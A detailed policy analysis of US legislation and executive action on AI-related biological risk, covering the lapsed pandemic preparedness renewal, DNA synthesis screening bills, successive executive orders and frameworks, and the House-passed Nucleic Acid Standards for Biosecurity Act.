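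According to Reiling, differences between the House proposals held up further progress, and House Republicans and Democrats eventually introduced separate bills. The last action on the Senate bill was its placement on the Senate calendar on 6 September 2023, according to LegiScan's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness and Response Act* (2023). Congress did not renew the law by the September deadline.

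### Whether anyone objected to the AI text

No member of Congress or industry group is on public record opposing section 407. PharmaVoice's survey of the provisions that could block the renewal covers drug prices, vouchers, shortages and antibiotics, but not AI. BIO's list of what it had won and lost also omits AI. A one-time study by the National Academies cost companies nothing, so they had little reason to oppose it.

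D'Souza argued that the gene synthesis section, section 405, should be stronger. She objected that it would create a database of harmful sequences without stopping companies from making them, and warned that it "may do more harm than good" by making dangerous genetic information easier to find. She proposed that Congress instead write into law the screening requirements in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and apply them to private buyers as well as federal agencies.

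The text supports her point about the missing duty. The danger of the database is harder to judge. Section 405 required a public docket for suggestions but did not require the secretary to publish the list, so the risk would have depended on how the department handled both. Providers also need a shared list to screen consistently, even when screening is voluntary.

PharmaVoice cites an op-ed in which Richard Burr, a former senator, and Julie Gerberding, a former CDC director, argued that Congress could pass only a "lean" renewal that extended expiring programs and changed little else. They made this argument without mentioning the AI study, but by their reasoning any new section, however sensible, made the bill harder to pass because it gave someone a reason to reopen negotiations. The Senate bill partly supports their argument, since the provisions that divided the parties were additions.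 But the House committee divided over a fairly lean text, largely because Democrats wanted more in it, so shortening the bill would not have been enough to pass it.

### The December 2024 funding package

The renewal, which had been unable to get a floor vote by itself, got a second chance at the end of the 118th Congress. The parties agreed on a broad health package that included PAHPA, and negotiators added the package to the government funding bill that Congress needed to pass before the holidays.

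Members of President-elect Trump's transition team then raised concerns about the size and scope of the legislation. Congress removed the PAHPA renewal along with many other provisions, as Murphy recounts. S. 2333 expired a few weeks later, on 3 January 2025. Two of its four sponsors left the Senate at the same time, because Casey had lost his seat in the November election and Romney had not run again.

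Neither Murphy nor Reiling mentions AI or gene synthesis in describing the package. Negotiators had 17 months to trim the committee's text, so they may have cut the AI study before the transition team saw the bill. If the study was still in the bill, it was too small to have prompted the objection. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the transition team considered the merits of studying AI and biological threats.

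The episode shows a drawback of attaching provisions to a large bill. Negotiators from both parties accepted the health package because it contained something for many of them, but those additions also made it long enough for opponents to attack as a whole. When leaders had to shorten it within days, they had no time to consider each provision, and a two-page study order had no constituency that could have insisted on an exception.

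### What continued without a renewal

Most of PAHPA's programs kept running after September 2023. Congress can appropriate money for a program even after its authorization expires, and it can pass short extensions for authorities with end dates. Murphy writes that Congress "cobbled together" the authorization for many of the programs through continuing resolutions, the stopgap bills that keep the government open when lawmakers have not agreed on full-year spending. Reiling adds that Congress included some of the extensions in ordinary appropriations bills.

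The hospital and health department grants were still supporting state and local work in early 2026, according to Murphy. ASPR's *The PHEMCE Ensures Effective Medical Countermeasure Coordination* (2026), an August blog post, reported that senior officials were still meeting regularly in the group that sets federal priorities for countermeasures. The 2019 renewal had written that group into law. In October, ASPR's *HHS Seeks Experts to Help Strengthen the Nation's Health Preparedness* (2026) invited applications for two advisory committees. One of them, the National Biodefense Science Board, considers how advances in biotechnology and genetic engineering may affect national security. The board could consider AI as part of that work but, unlike the academies under section 407, is not required to.

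An administration may not use legal authority or funding even if Congress continues it. For example, the American Society for Microbiology noted in February 2026 that the president's advisory council on antibiotic-resistant bacteria, which the 2019 renewal had authorized, had not met since early 2025 (ASM, 2026).

The extensions kept the main programs running past the missed deadline, but they also removed much of the pressure that had made PAHPA an attractive bill to attach other provisions to. Leaders could put off the renewal again with few immediate consequences. Stopgap extensions usually change a date without adding new policy, so the AI and gene synthesis sections had no place in them. Health officials still complain of the uncertainty, but it gives leaders less reason to hold a floor vote than a program about to close would.

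### The 2026 renewal

Representative Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, took over the House renewal effort in early 2026 with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They asked interested groups what a new bill should contain. Having one sponsor from each party addressed the main failure of 2023, when House Republicans and Democrats had competing proposals.

Two of the published responses suggest that AI had become a smaller part of the discussion. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) returned to S. 2333 and endorsed two sections, which authorize the CDC's monitoring of wastewater for disease and support a network of high-containment laboratories. It did not mention the sections on AI or gene synthesis. On biosecurity, ASM asked Congress to have agencies and outside experts review the government's powers, find gaps and overlaps, and produce a plan to streamline the oversight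 of pathogen research. ASM complained of confusion after the Trump administration halted a 2024 oversight policy shortly before it took effect. By February 2026 the White House had not issued the replacement, although its own order had allowed 120 days.

GHTC concentrated on BARDA. It asked for $775 million a year for the agency's work on emerging infections, a new five-year strategy, support for mRNA technology and regular public reports on investments. It also encouraged the sponsors to attach bills on antibiotic resistance to the renewal. None of its requests concerned AI. Other respondents may have raised it, but anyone who did was competing with groups that had larger and older demands.

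The administration's stated priorities did not include AI either, at least in Murphy's account of a panel at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. John Knox, then principal deputy at ASPR, spoke about streamlining the agency and shifting responsibility for preparedness toward states. Tom Inglesby, whose center had endorsed the assessment bill in 2023, talked about stockpiles, supply chains and the uncertainty the lapse had caused.

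Dunn and Trahan introduced their bill on 24 November 2026. It keeps the acronym PAHPA under a new name, the Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act. In the announcement, *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), Trahan cites measles and flu as reasons to act, and Dunn cites Ebola, reports of a suspected plague-related incident in Russia, and Iran's nuclear ambitions. Neither their statements nor the outline of the programs the bill would renew mentions AI or synthetic DNA. The sponsors are not presenting the bill as a response to AI, though its text could still include a small study provision, like section 407 in 2023.

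The bill was introduced less than six weeks before the end of the 119th Congress, and no committee markup was on record at the start of December 2026. The one obvious vehicle is the next government funding bill, because the current continuing resolution expires on 11 December, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The firm also warned that a White House plan, announced in September, to cancel money Congress had already approved, much of it for the health department, could complicate the funding talks. A year-end deal could include the renewal, as negotiators tried to arrange in 2024, but it would contain an AI or gene synthesis provision only if negotiators agreed to include one.

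## The first gene synthesis bills and the executive orders that followed

The gene synthesis section in the Senate's 2023 PAHPA bill grew out of two stand-alone bills from the same week. The Securing Gene Synthesis Act, led by Eshoo and Markey, would have directed the health department to regulate providers. The Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act, from Hickenlooper and Budd, would have directed the department to rewrite its voluntary guidance. Congress passed neither bill, but two presidents have since applied part of the Eshoo-Markey proposal to buyers who take federal research money.

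Neither bill mentions AI, and the sponsors did not rely on it when they argued for the bills in July 2023. Markey's office presented the Securing Gene Synthesis Act as a response to the danger that a synthetic pathogen could start a new pandemic, and raised AI only in connection with his separate assessment bill. The one-page case that Hickenlooper and Budd published also leaves AI out. DNA screening became linked to AI three months later, when President Biden included it in an executive order on AI and members of Congress began to cite AI when defending it.

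### The Securing Gene Synthesis Act

The Securing Gene Synthesis Act would amend section 351A of the Public Health Service Act, the legal basis for the Federal Select Agent Program. It would add duties to the security rules that the health secretary already writes for dangerous pathogens and toxins.

The secretary would first weigh the risks, costs and benefits of different screening rules and identify those that could detect misuse at a reasonable cost. The secretary would then have to require providers and makers of synthesis equipment to screen, verify that they complied, and set fees to support enforcement. These rules would apply to a provider regardless of who its customers were.

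A purchasing rule would add commercial pressure by allowing federal agencies, and "any entity receiving Federal funds", to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and synthesis machines only from companies that the department had at least provisionally verified. The rule is not limited to research grants, so it could have covered a hospital or a drug company that received federal money for another purpose.

The bill covers custom DNA and RNA, whether single-stranded or double-stranded, that a company makes from scratch. It excludes loose chemical building blocks, the short pieces that laboratories use to copy DNA, and material cloned from existing genes when the provider never sees the design. A provider is anyone who makes such products for a customer in the United States or distributes them there, which would include a foreign company shipping to an American laboratory. The secretary could exempt any class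 of company after considering the costs and benefits.

The bill requires companies to screen sequences down to the shortest length that allows "an unambiguous analysis" of possible misuse, but it doesn't give a number. Short sequences may struggle to meet that test, because a short stretch from a dangerous virus may also occur in a harmless relative. A secretary who read "unambiguous" strictly might have set a long minimum, and a buyer could then have ordered shorter pieces without screening and joined them in the laboratory.

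The bill also does not explicitly require companies to check their customers, although the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security welcomed it as requiring them to screen orders and investigate who was placing them. It requires only "screening protocols to detect misuse". The department probably would have interpreted that phrase to include customer verification, since its existing guidance recommended it, but the bill does not oblige it to do so. The bill also does not mention keeping records or reporting suspicious orders.

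The bill also sets no deadline for the regulation, so the department could have spent years on the cost-benefit work before requiring anything of a provider. The only date in the bill is 1 January 2026, by which the secretary would have had to tell Congress how federal agencies that fund or conduct life sciences research were complying.

The House bill's funding penalty appears to contain a drafting mistake. The government could revoke or withhold federal research funding from anyone who violated subsection (b)(2)(E), but that paragraph covers fees, and the purchasing rule is in paragraph (F). Under the literal text, a university that bought DNA from an unverified supplier would have kept its grants. The Senate version, S. 2400, cleans up other wording but repeats this error. A committee could easily have fixed it at a markup. The penalty would not have affected providers without research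 grants, but they might have faced the select agent program's existing penalties, since the screening rule would have been part of that program's regulations.

Neither bill received a markup. Congress Docket records the House bill's last action as its referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee's health subcommittee on 21 July 2023, and its entry for S. 2400 ends with the referral to the Senate health committee on 19 July. The House bill had two cosponsors, both Democrats, according to The Lobby News, whose page on the Senate version lists none. Republicans controlled the House, so a bill to regulate an industry had poor prospects there with only Democrats supporting it.

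### The Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act

A bipartisan bill from Senators Hickenlooper and Budd would have required much less of industry. The Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act, S. 2356, would have given the health secretary one year to update the department's 2010 guidance for companies that make double-stranded DNA. Following the new guidance would have been voluntary.

The guidance had to cover the same subjects as section 405 of the PAHPA bill, including customer verification and record keeping, which the Securing Gene Synthesis Act left out. It also had to help companies comply with the select agent rules and export controls that already applied to them. It would have told providers to look for sequences that "may contribute to toxicity, pathogenicity, or virulence", a criterion based on what a sequence does.

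The secretary would have set the minimum length. The definition of a provider also covered companies that ship living bacteria, viruses or fungi containing synthetic genes, and it did not depend on where the customer was.

The bill would also have had the department survey the companies, machines and software on the American market. According to Hickenlooper and Budd, the government had no way to assess the industry as a whole and no central database of sequences of concern. A survey could have given later legislators facts they lacked, but companies would not have had to answer the department's questions, nor would the department have had to send the results to Congress. In *Hickenlooper Pandemic Preparedness Legislation Passes Out of Committee*, John Hickenlooper's office (2023) described the bill as empowering the department to conduct "critical oversight" of the industry, which overstates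 what a survey and a set of recommendations would have done.

S. 2356 did not advance as a separate bill after it was referred to the health committee on 18 July 2023. That week, the committee approved a gene synthesis section in which Markey and Hickenlooper both claimed a part, but the wording is closer to Hickenlooper's S. 2356. A Senate committee draft from July 2023 has the same reference to bacteria, viruses and fungi as S. 2356, and almost the same definition of an equipment manufacturer. The approved section follows the outline of S. 2356, including its public docket for suggesting sequences of concern, and has little in common with Markey's Securing Gene Synthesis Act beyond the subject.

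Because the guidance was voluntary, companies had no reason to object to it, but it also imposed no requirement on the providers that most needed one, those that were not already screening orders.

The department then revised the guidance in 2023, which made much of S. 2356 unnecessary. According to ASPR's page on the revised version, it recommends checking everyone who receives material containing a sequence of concern, including anyone the first buyer passes it to, and keeping records of each such transfer. If Congress had passed the bill the day it was introduced, the department would have had until July 2024 to revise the guidance. The main provisions of the bill still not carried out were the public docket and the industry survey.

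### Executive Order 14110 and the letter to the White House

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.4 of the order deals with AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 180 days to write a framework for screening gene synthesis orders, and it directed agencies that fund life sciences research to require, as a condition of funding, that recipients buy from suppliers that follow the framework. It also directed the Department of Homeland Security to test how well the screening worked.

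This was a narrower version of the purchasing rule in the Securing Gene Synthesis Act. It omitted the bill's duty on every provider, which a president would have had difficulty imposing because the White House can attach conditions to federal grants but generally needs a statute to regulate sales between private parties.

Five Democrats and five Republicans in Congress, led by Representative Julia Brownley, a California Democrat, wrote to OSTP's director, Arati Prabhakar, on 1 April 2024 to support the order's screening provisions. They called screening a checkpoint between a digital model that supplies information about a pathogen and a person who wants to turn that information into a hazard. They conceded that building a pathogen from synthetic DNA was "still not straightforward in practice".

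Their requests went well beyond the order's outline. They wanted a federal database of sequences of concern and asked that it be confidential, which would have met D'Souza's objection to the Senate's version. Companies would also get a secure way to tell each other about alarming orders, so that a customer refused by one provider could not simply try the next. They wrote that existing efforts had achieved little because each company relied on a private database or had to share too much proprietary information. For foreign customers, they suggested borrowing from banks' identity checks.

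The members also asked for regular testing, in which outsiders would try to order dangerous sequences, with confidential reports twice a year. The tests would cover benchtop synthesizers and the companies' cybersecurity, and draw on advice from the intelligence agencies. They wanted allies to adopt matching standards, and wrote that companies complained most about inconsistent rules across borders.

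AI became a main argument for screening in the release that Brownley's office issued with the letter. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, tied the letter to their work on the House's AI task force. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, welcomed AI's uses in medicine but warned that "bad actors" could misuse it. Thirteen organizations and companies supported the letter, including the DNA maker Twist Bioscience, the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and the screening company Aclid. By early 2024, screening had support from Republicans in Congress and from industry, neither of which had been evident for the Securing Gene Synthesis Act a year earlier.

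### The 2024 framework

OSTP released its framework on 29 April 2024. According to ASPR's page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, anyone receiving federal life sciences money would have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from companies that followed the framework. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, lists those companies' obligations: screening sequences and customers, reporting suspicious orders to the FBI, keeping records, and meeting basic information security requirements.

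Providers attested to their own compliance. This let the government start quickly, without building an inspection system, but buyers had to rely on a supplier's word. A staff paper that the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology published the same month explains why this was weak assurance. The government knew little about what companies did in practice, and the staff thought that even members of the industry's own consortium needed checking. They also noted that existing screening did not account for AI that could design sequences to evade it, although they thought this was probably beyond the technology of the time. The Microsoft-led study published in October 2025 found such a gap in screening software.

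The Securing Gene Synthesis Act would have required the Department of Health and Human Services to verify providers. The framework was weaker on verification and did nothing about providers whose customers had no federal funding. It was more complete in other respects, because the bill left customer checks, reports and records to a future regulation.

### The revocation and a missed deadline

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The framework, which OSTP had issued as a separate document, outlasted the order, and more than three months later the new administration still treated it as something to revise.

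Trump ordered that revision on 5 May 2025 in Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research. The order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 framework. It also moved screening from AI policy to the oversight of biological research, which Trump's supporters had their own reasons for wanting to tighten. That made it harder to dismiss screening as a leftover from Biden's approach to AI.

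Trump's AI Action Plan revived the AI argument within months, in July 2025, and called for mechanisms to enforce sequence and customer screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative noted in its September 2025 recommendations that the plan treated voluntary adherence as insufficient. Advocates of a law could now cite presidents from both parties in support.

The 90 days ran out in early August 2025 with no new framework, and the delay lasted 15 months. *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, a September 2026 ChinaTalk commentary, says the administration dropped the Biden framework, promised something bigger and more enforceable, and then largely lost interest in biosecurity.

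In the meantime, the status of the old rules was confusing. ASPR's website still displayed the 2024 framework, with a notice that agencies would revise or replace it. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, warned in early October 2026 that a change to the federal screening standard would take effect on 13 October. Providers would have to start detecting sequences with dangerous functions, even if they resembled nothing on a government list. Officials had promised to issue guidance on how to do this before the deadline but had not done so. Companies could either spend money preparing for a standard the White House had said it would replace, or wait and risk falling out of compliance.

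The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted the problem in July 2025 in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*. It argued that companies would build screening systems only if they expected the demand to last, and that "policy whiplash between administrations" would weaken that expectation. It asked Congress to write the funding rule into law and to include a procedure for updating the technical details without new legislation.

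The second request matters as much as the first. A statute that fixed the 2025 rules in detail would have protected companies from policy changes under a new president, but it might have left them with an outdated test for dangerous sequences. The Securing Gene Synthesis Act avoided fixing the rules in detail by leaving nearly everything to the health secretary, but it did not require the secretary to revisit the regulation.

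### The policy of 5 November 2026

The White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), on 5 November 2026. Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and the organizations they pass that money to, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The policy takes effect in phases and will be fully in force in October 2027, four years after Biden's order. The Nuclear Threat Initiative published a detailed account of the policy a week after its release.

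To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more for known dangers, using software or a service that NIST has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years, the period already used in the industry's own protocol.

Many genes are a thousand nucleotides or longer, so under a 50-nucleotide threshold a buyer could not escape screening merely by cutting a gene into a handful of pieces. A fixed number also gives companies a certainty that the 2023 bill's "unambiguous analysis" test did not. But short sequences match by coincidence more often, so the low threshold will produce more false alarms. Much will depend on NIST, which will maintain both the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them.

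Even a cutoff of 50 may eventually be too long. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the biosecurity nonprofit Sentinel Bio the day after the policy's release, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) welcomed the policy as a big step that left some problems open. They report that researchers have found new ways to assemble whole genomes from very short pieces, so screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself. They also think AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate unless they are updated. They propose developing screening for ever shorter fragments, but acknowledge that screening could one day become too weak to remain a priority.

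NSTM-6 replaces self-attestation with testing. NIST will write the standards for screening and verification, and will test screeners and suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them, much as the ten members of Congress proposed in 2024. Verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they cannot resolve. Direct reporting makes it harder for a supplier to overlook a suspicious order from a good customer. Investigators could also receive many reports of harmless orders, depending on how NIST sets the thresholds and procedures.

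The largest technical advance on the 2024 framework is in the rules for benchtop synthesizers. The framework dealt with the sale of the machines, while NSTM-6 requires the machine itself to block any job that a verified screener has not authorized. It can run offline only in limited circumstances and under conditions that NIST has verified. For this to work, manufacturers will have to build controls that a skilled owner cannot easily remove. As far as Monrad and colleagues can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers.

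The penalties fall mainly on recipients of federal money. The policy ties compliance to federal payment decisions under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to centralize purchasing. A supplier that fails NIST's tests presumably risks losing its certification and, as a result, all customers who depend on federal grants.

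| | Securing Gene Synthesis Act (2023) | Framework of 2024 | NSTM-6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers with only private customers | Must screen | Exempt | Exempt |
| Limit on buyers | Anyone receiving federal funds | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | Recipients and subrecipients of federal life sciences funding |
| Check on providers | Verification by the health department | Self-attestation | NIST verification and testing |
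| Benchtop synthesizers | Makers must adopt screening | Rules on sale | Machine refuses unauthorized jobs |
| Force | Statute, if enacted | Executive policy | Executive policy |

### Buyers outside the policy

NSTM-6 encourages applying the policy to all orders, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative finds no mechanism for enforcing this and no detail on how to pursue it. Privately funded buyers therefore remain free to buy from any supplier. The people who raise the most concern about AI-assisted attacks, such as novices working at home with a chatbot, are mostly in this group because they do not have federal research grants.

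A purchasing rule can still protect against such a person indirectly. A provider that installs a verified screener to keep federally funded laboratories as customers may find it simpler to screen every order. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign companies may similarly adopt screening to keep access to the American market, even if their own governments do not require it. If most large providers do this, private buyers will have fewer places to order without screening.

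A malicious buyer needs only one supplier that does not screen. NSTM-6's preamble acknowledges that responsible companies have had to compete against those that skip safeguards. If the government publishes a list of certified suppliers, the policy may even make those that do not screen easier to identify. Monrad and colleagues want policies to keep attackers uncertain about which supplier might let an order through.

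The policy's other weakness is that it depends on later decisions. It calls for a review at least every four years, whoever is president. NIST's work is "subject to the availability of funding", which must come from Congress, although Congress did not write the policy. If the money falls short, NIST may verify too few screeners for suppliers to meet the October 2027 date.

### Whether executive action relieved the pressure on Congress

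In the Brownley release, Markey said that Biden's order advanced safety measures from his Securing Gene Synthesis Act, and that he would keep working to pass the bill. A president who adopts part of a bill endorses the idea, but also gives the sponsor's colleagues a reason to think the problem has already been dealt with.

Some evidence suggests that the order reduced pressure for legislation. In their letter, the ten members asked the White House for a framework and a briefing, but they did not mention the Securing Gene Synthesis Act or ask for a law. Five Republicans signed the letter, although none had cosponsored Eshoo's bill, which suggests that they preferred a condition on grants to industry regulation. The order let them support screening without voting for a mandate.

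The House bill would probably have expired in committee even without Biden's executive order. Its last recorded action came on 21 July 2023, more than three months before he signed the order, and by then the Senate committee had already chosen voluntary guidance for its PAHPA bill. There was therefore little pressure to legislate that the order could have relieved.

The order also gave later advocates something specific to extend. Within three weeks, D'Souza was asking Congress to write the order's screening requirements into law and apply them to private buyers. The revocation in January 2025 and the long wait after the missed deadline then became the best argument for a statute, because they showed that companies and laboratories could not rely on a policy that changed with the president. The two bills that cover the whole market appeared in 2026, while the replacement was overdue. Pfluger,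 who had signed the 2024 letter, is a lead sponsor of the House bill. Pressure from outside Congress grew over the same months. In June 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies and of American DNA makers signed the open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), which the Foundation for American Innovation helped organize.

In 2023 Eshoo and Markey proposed a rule for every gene synthesis provider, with a purchasing limit to reinforce it. Each administration since then has started from the purchasing limit, and advocates have had to argue separately for covering everyone else. On balance, executive action seems to have kept the idea under discussion while making the narrower version look normal.

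NSTM-6 could relieve more of the pressure on Congress to legislate than Biden's order did, because it is much stronger. Members reluctant to regulate the industry can now point to federal verification, tests and penalties, and reasonably propose waiting to see how they work. The system will not be in full force until October 2027, nine months into the 120th Congress. Supporters of a law can answer that NIST will already have built most of what a national rule needs, so extending it to private buyers would cost the government relatively little. The major American synthesis companies also support a law, since they will pay for verified screening under NSTM-6 whether or not their cheaper competitors have to.

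## The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act

The House of Representatives passed the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, a DNA screening bill, on 20 July 2026, while the executive branch was still working on its replacement policy. The bill would have NIST study how well screening works and help industry develop better standards for it, but would not require companies to follow those standards or to screen at all.

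### A DNA bill in an AI package

Representatives Yadira Caraveo, a Colorado Democrat, and Rich McCormick, the Georgia Republican who had signed the April 2024 letter on screening, introduced the first version on 30 July 2024. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2024), H.R. 9194, would have authorized $5 million a year for NIST from fiscal year 2025 through 2029. Because the bill assigned the work to NIST, it went to the House science committee instead of the health committees, where the 2023 screening bills had stalled.

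The science committee took it up six weeks later, on 11 September 2024, in a markup of nine AI bills. The chairman, Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, told members that none of the nine would impose regulations or burdensome requirements. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas at Full Committee Markup*, he said a DNA bill belonged in the package because AI was transforming how companies synthesize DNA and RNA, and screening tools had to keep pace. This is slightly inaccurate, since AI has changed how people design sequences more than how companies make them, but his conclusion about screening still holds. In *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement for Full Committee Markup of Nine Bills*, Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat, summarized NIST's tasks under the bill without mentioning AI and called all nine bills good.

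The committee approved the whole package by voice vote. The Center for AI Policy, an AI safety group, was more enthusiastic than either party's leader. Its *CAIP Welcomes Useful AI Bills From House SS&T Committee* (2024) strongly endorsed H.R. 9194 as a push toward standards that would keep terrorists and criminals from buying AI-designed DNA. Both the group and Lucas called the bill the "Nucleic Acid Screening for Biosecurity Act", but the printed title uses the more accurate word "Standards" instead of "Screening".

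BillTrack50, a legislative tracker, shows no action on H.R. 9194 after the committee vote. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) issued its cost estimate on 18 December 2024, about two weeks before the 118th Congress ended. The estimate, *H.R. 9194, Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2024), put the cost at $23 million over five years and $2 million after that. By then Caraveo had lost her seat, so the bill needed a new lead sponsor and a new number in the next Congress.

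Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, took over and, with McCormick, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025), H.R. 3029, on 28 April 2025. They had moved the funding years forward by one, corrected a typing error, and left the rest of the text unchanged. The committee approved the bill by voice vote the next day, according to the action list kept by Open States. It could act that quickly because its members already knew what was in the bill.

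### What NIST would do

H.R. 3029 amends the part of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 that deals with NIST's research on engineering biology. Its main provision orders the agency to carry out "measurement research" on biosecurity in DNA and RNA synthesis. This could involve assembling a set of dangerous and harmless sequences, running several screening programs on them, and counting the missed threats and false alarms. Without a common test, synthesis providers and their customers cannot easily tell how well the providers' screening software works.

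The research would cover five subjects:

- testing to make screening more accurate and reliable
- security and access controls for databases of sequences of concern
- technical guidance on putting screening into operation
- best practices and standards for conformity assessment
- methods for evaluating whether all of this has any effect

The last subject is unusual among the screening bills and orders since 2023, and NIST would have to work out how to measure whether screening is effective.

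NIST would also have to convene a consortium of companies, universities, nonprofit organizations and customers. Its members would agree on priorities and best practices for screening purchases of synthetic DNA and RNA, update them periodically, and draw up roadmaps for the research. NIST would report the consortium's findings to the House science committee and the Senate commerce committee within 18 months of its first meeting. The bill sets no date for that meeting, so NIST would decide when the 18 months begin.

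The bill leaves many of the hard questions to this process. It does not define a sequence of concern, set a minimum sequence length for screening, or mention benchtop synthesizers. It does not mention customer verification by name either, although "procurement screening" could include checks on who is buying. A research bill can leave these questions open, but the 2023 bills had to settle them or assign them to a regulator because they directed companies or the health department on what screening should consist of.

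The bill mentions AI only once, in a clause outside the screening provision. That clause adds risk management in engineering biology and biomanufacturing to the subjects of NIST's existing research, "including risks associated with the use of artificial intelligence". NIST could therefore meet the screening provision's terms without testing screening software against AI-redesigned proteins, the weakness that the Microsoft-led study exposed. It would probably include such sequences anyway, since it would be told to test accuracy.

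The bill authorizes $5 million a year to carry out the screening subsection, but the AI clause is in a different subsection. Read literally, the bill would require NIST to pay for the broader work on AI risks from other funds. The $5 million is also part of what Congress authorizes for NIST's laboratories, so it might reduce funding for other research. CBO's *H.R. 3029, Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025), however, describes the sum as covering both the risk management work and the screening work. It estimates a cost of $24 million through 2030 and $1 million after that, if Congress appropriates the full amount.

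### The text that passed

The House passed H.R. 3029 with an amendment that formally replaced everything after the opening words of the bill. But the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026) differs from the 2025 text only in its funding years, which became 2027 through 2031. The yearly amount stayed at $5 million.

The House added no sunset clause, so NIST's duties would continue until Congress repealed them, but the authorization of funding expires after fiscal year 2031. Congress could keep funding the work after that, as it has with the lapsed pandemic preparedness programs, or leave NIST with the duties and no dedicated money.

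Neither version of the bill states that the standards are voluntary, though supporters constantly describe them that way. They are right about the bill's direct effect, since it gives NIST no power over companies and contains no penalties. CBO also found no private-sector mandate. But the text does not prevent others from making the standards compulsory. A funding agency could require grantees to buy from suppliers that meet them, and a later Congress could write them into a regulation.

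This had already begun to happen under the 2024 framework. According to a compliance guide by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, providers could choose their own screening software, but it was supposed to meet NIST's standards where these were available. A clause barring mandatory use would have obstructed such arrangements, so leaving it out was probably the most useful choice the drafters made, whether or not they intended it.

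### From committee to the floor

The U.S. House of Representatives published the committee's formal report, House Report 119-751, on 16 July 2026, almost 15 months after the committee's vote. The bill reached the floor four days later. Only the dates in the text had changed, so drafting cannot explain the delay. Leaders probably had little reason to hurry with H.R. 3029, as with the study bills of 2023.

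Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who now chairs the science committee, brought the bill up under suspension of the rules on 20 July. He and Salinas were the only speakers, and both supported it. The Congressional Record's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026) shows that the House passed it that day without a recorded vote. The presiding officer judged that two-thirds of those voting were in favor, and nobody asked for a count. Salinas's office dated its announcement 21 July, the day the Senate received the bill. *Rep. Andrea Salinas Celebrates the Passage of Two Bipartisan Bills* (2026) refers to "overwhelming bipartisan support", which is plausible, but no tally exists to confirm it.

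Babin argued for the bill without mentioning AI. He said that responsible providers already screen their orders and customers, but that the lack of common technical standards was becoming a biosecurity risk in such a fast-moving field. He assured members that NIST "does not regulate industry" and that the bill would create no new regulatory regime.

Salinas talked mostly about competitiveness. She argued that American biotechnology needed consumers' trust to stay ahead of foreign rivals, and that standards would help earn that trust while keeping jobs in the country. She mentioned Twist Bioscience, a DNA maker with operations in her district. She spent one sentence on AI, saying that safety needed more work now that AI systems can design DNA and RNA sequences. The bill had first advanced in a package of AI legislation, but it passed the House mainly as support for the biotechnology industry.

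The announcement from the sponsor's office presented the bill as writing into law the screening work outlined in President Biden's revoked executive order on AI, a connection neither speaker mentioned on the floor. The Republican House passed the bill with no audible dissent. It helped that the screening work came from the least contentious part of Biden's policy, and that Babin could describe the bill entirely in terms of industry and standards.

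The Senate received the bill on 21 July and referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, according to BillTrack50. The tracker Modern Action still lists that referral as the latest action, and no Senate hearing, markup or vote was on record at the start of December 2026. The bill could still pass by unanimous consent or as part of a year-end package, but otherwise it expires on 3 January 2027.

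### "Without regulation"

The House Science Committee's Republican majority promoted the bill in a one-page summary, *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, saying that it "strengthens biosecurity without regulation". When the House passed the bill, the committee again stressed that the standards were voluntary and brought no new federal mandates.

The bill imposed no mandate on industry, partly to secure votes. A mandate would have given some Republicans a reason to object and could have kept the bill from being considered under suspension of the rules. Lucas had already linked the nine AI bills in 2024 to Speaker Mike Johnson's goals of encouraging innovation and keeping the country's competitive edge. Choosing NIST also helped. It had no regulatory role in DNA sales, so members could give it more work without seeming to create a new regulator.

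The one-page summary makes a serious argument that the biology is too complex for officials to set good standards alone, and that scientists, companies and security experts have to develop them together. If a regulator requires a test before anyone knows how well it works, companies may spend heavily on a poor one and then be required to keep using it. Ram found that providers were still waiting for the promised guidance days before the October 2026 deadline for screening by function, which gives this argument some support.

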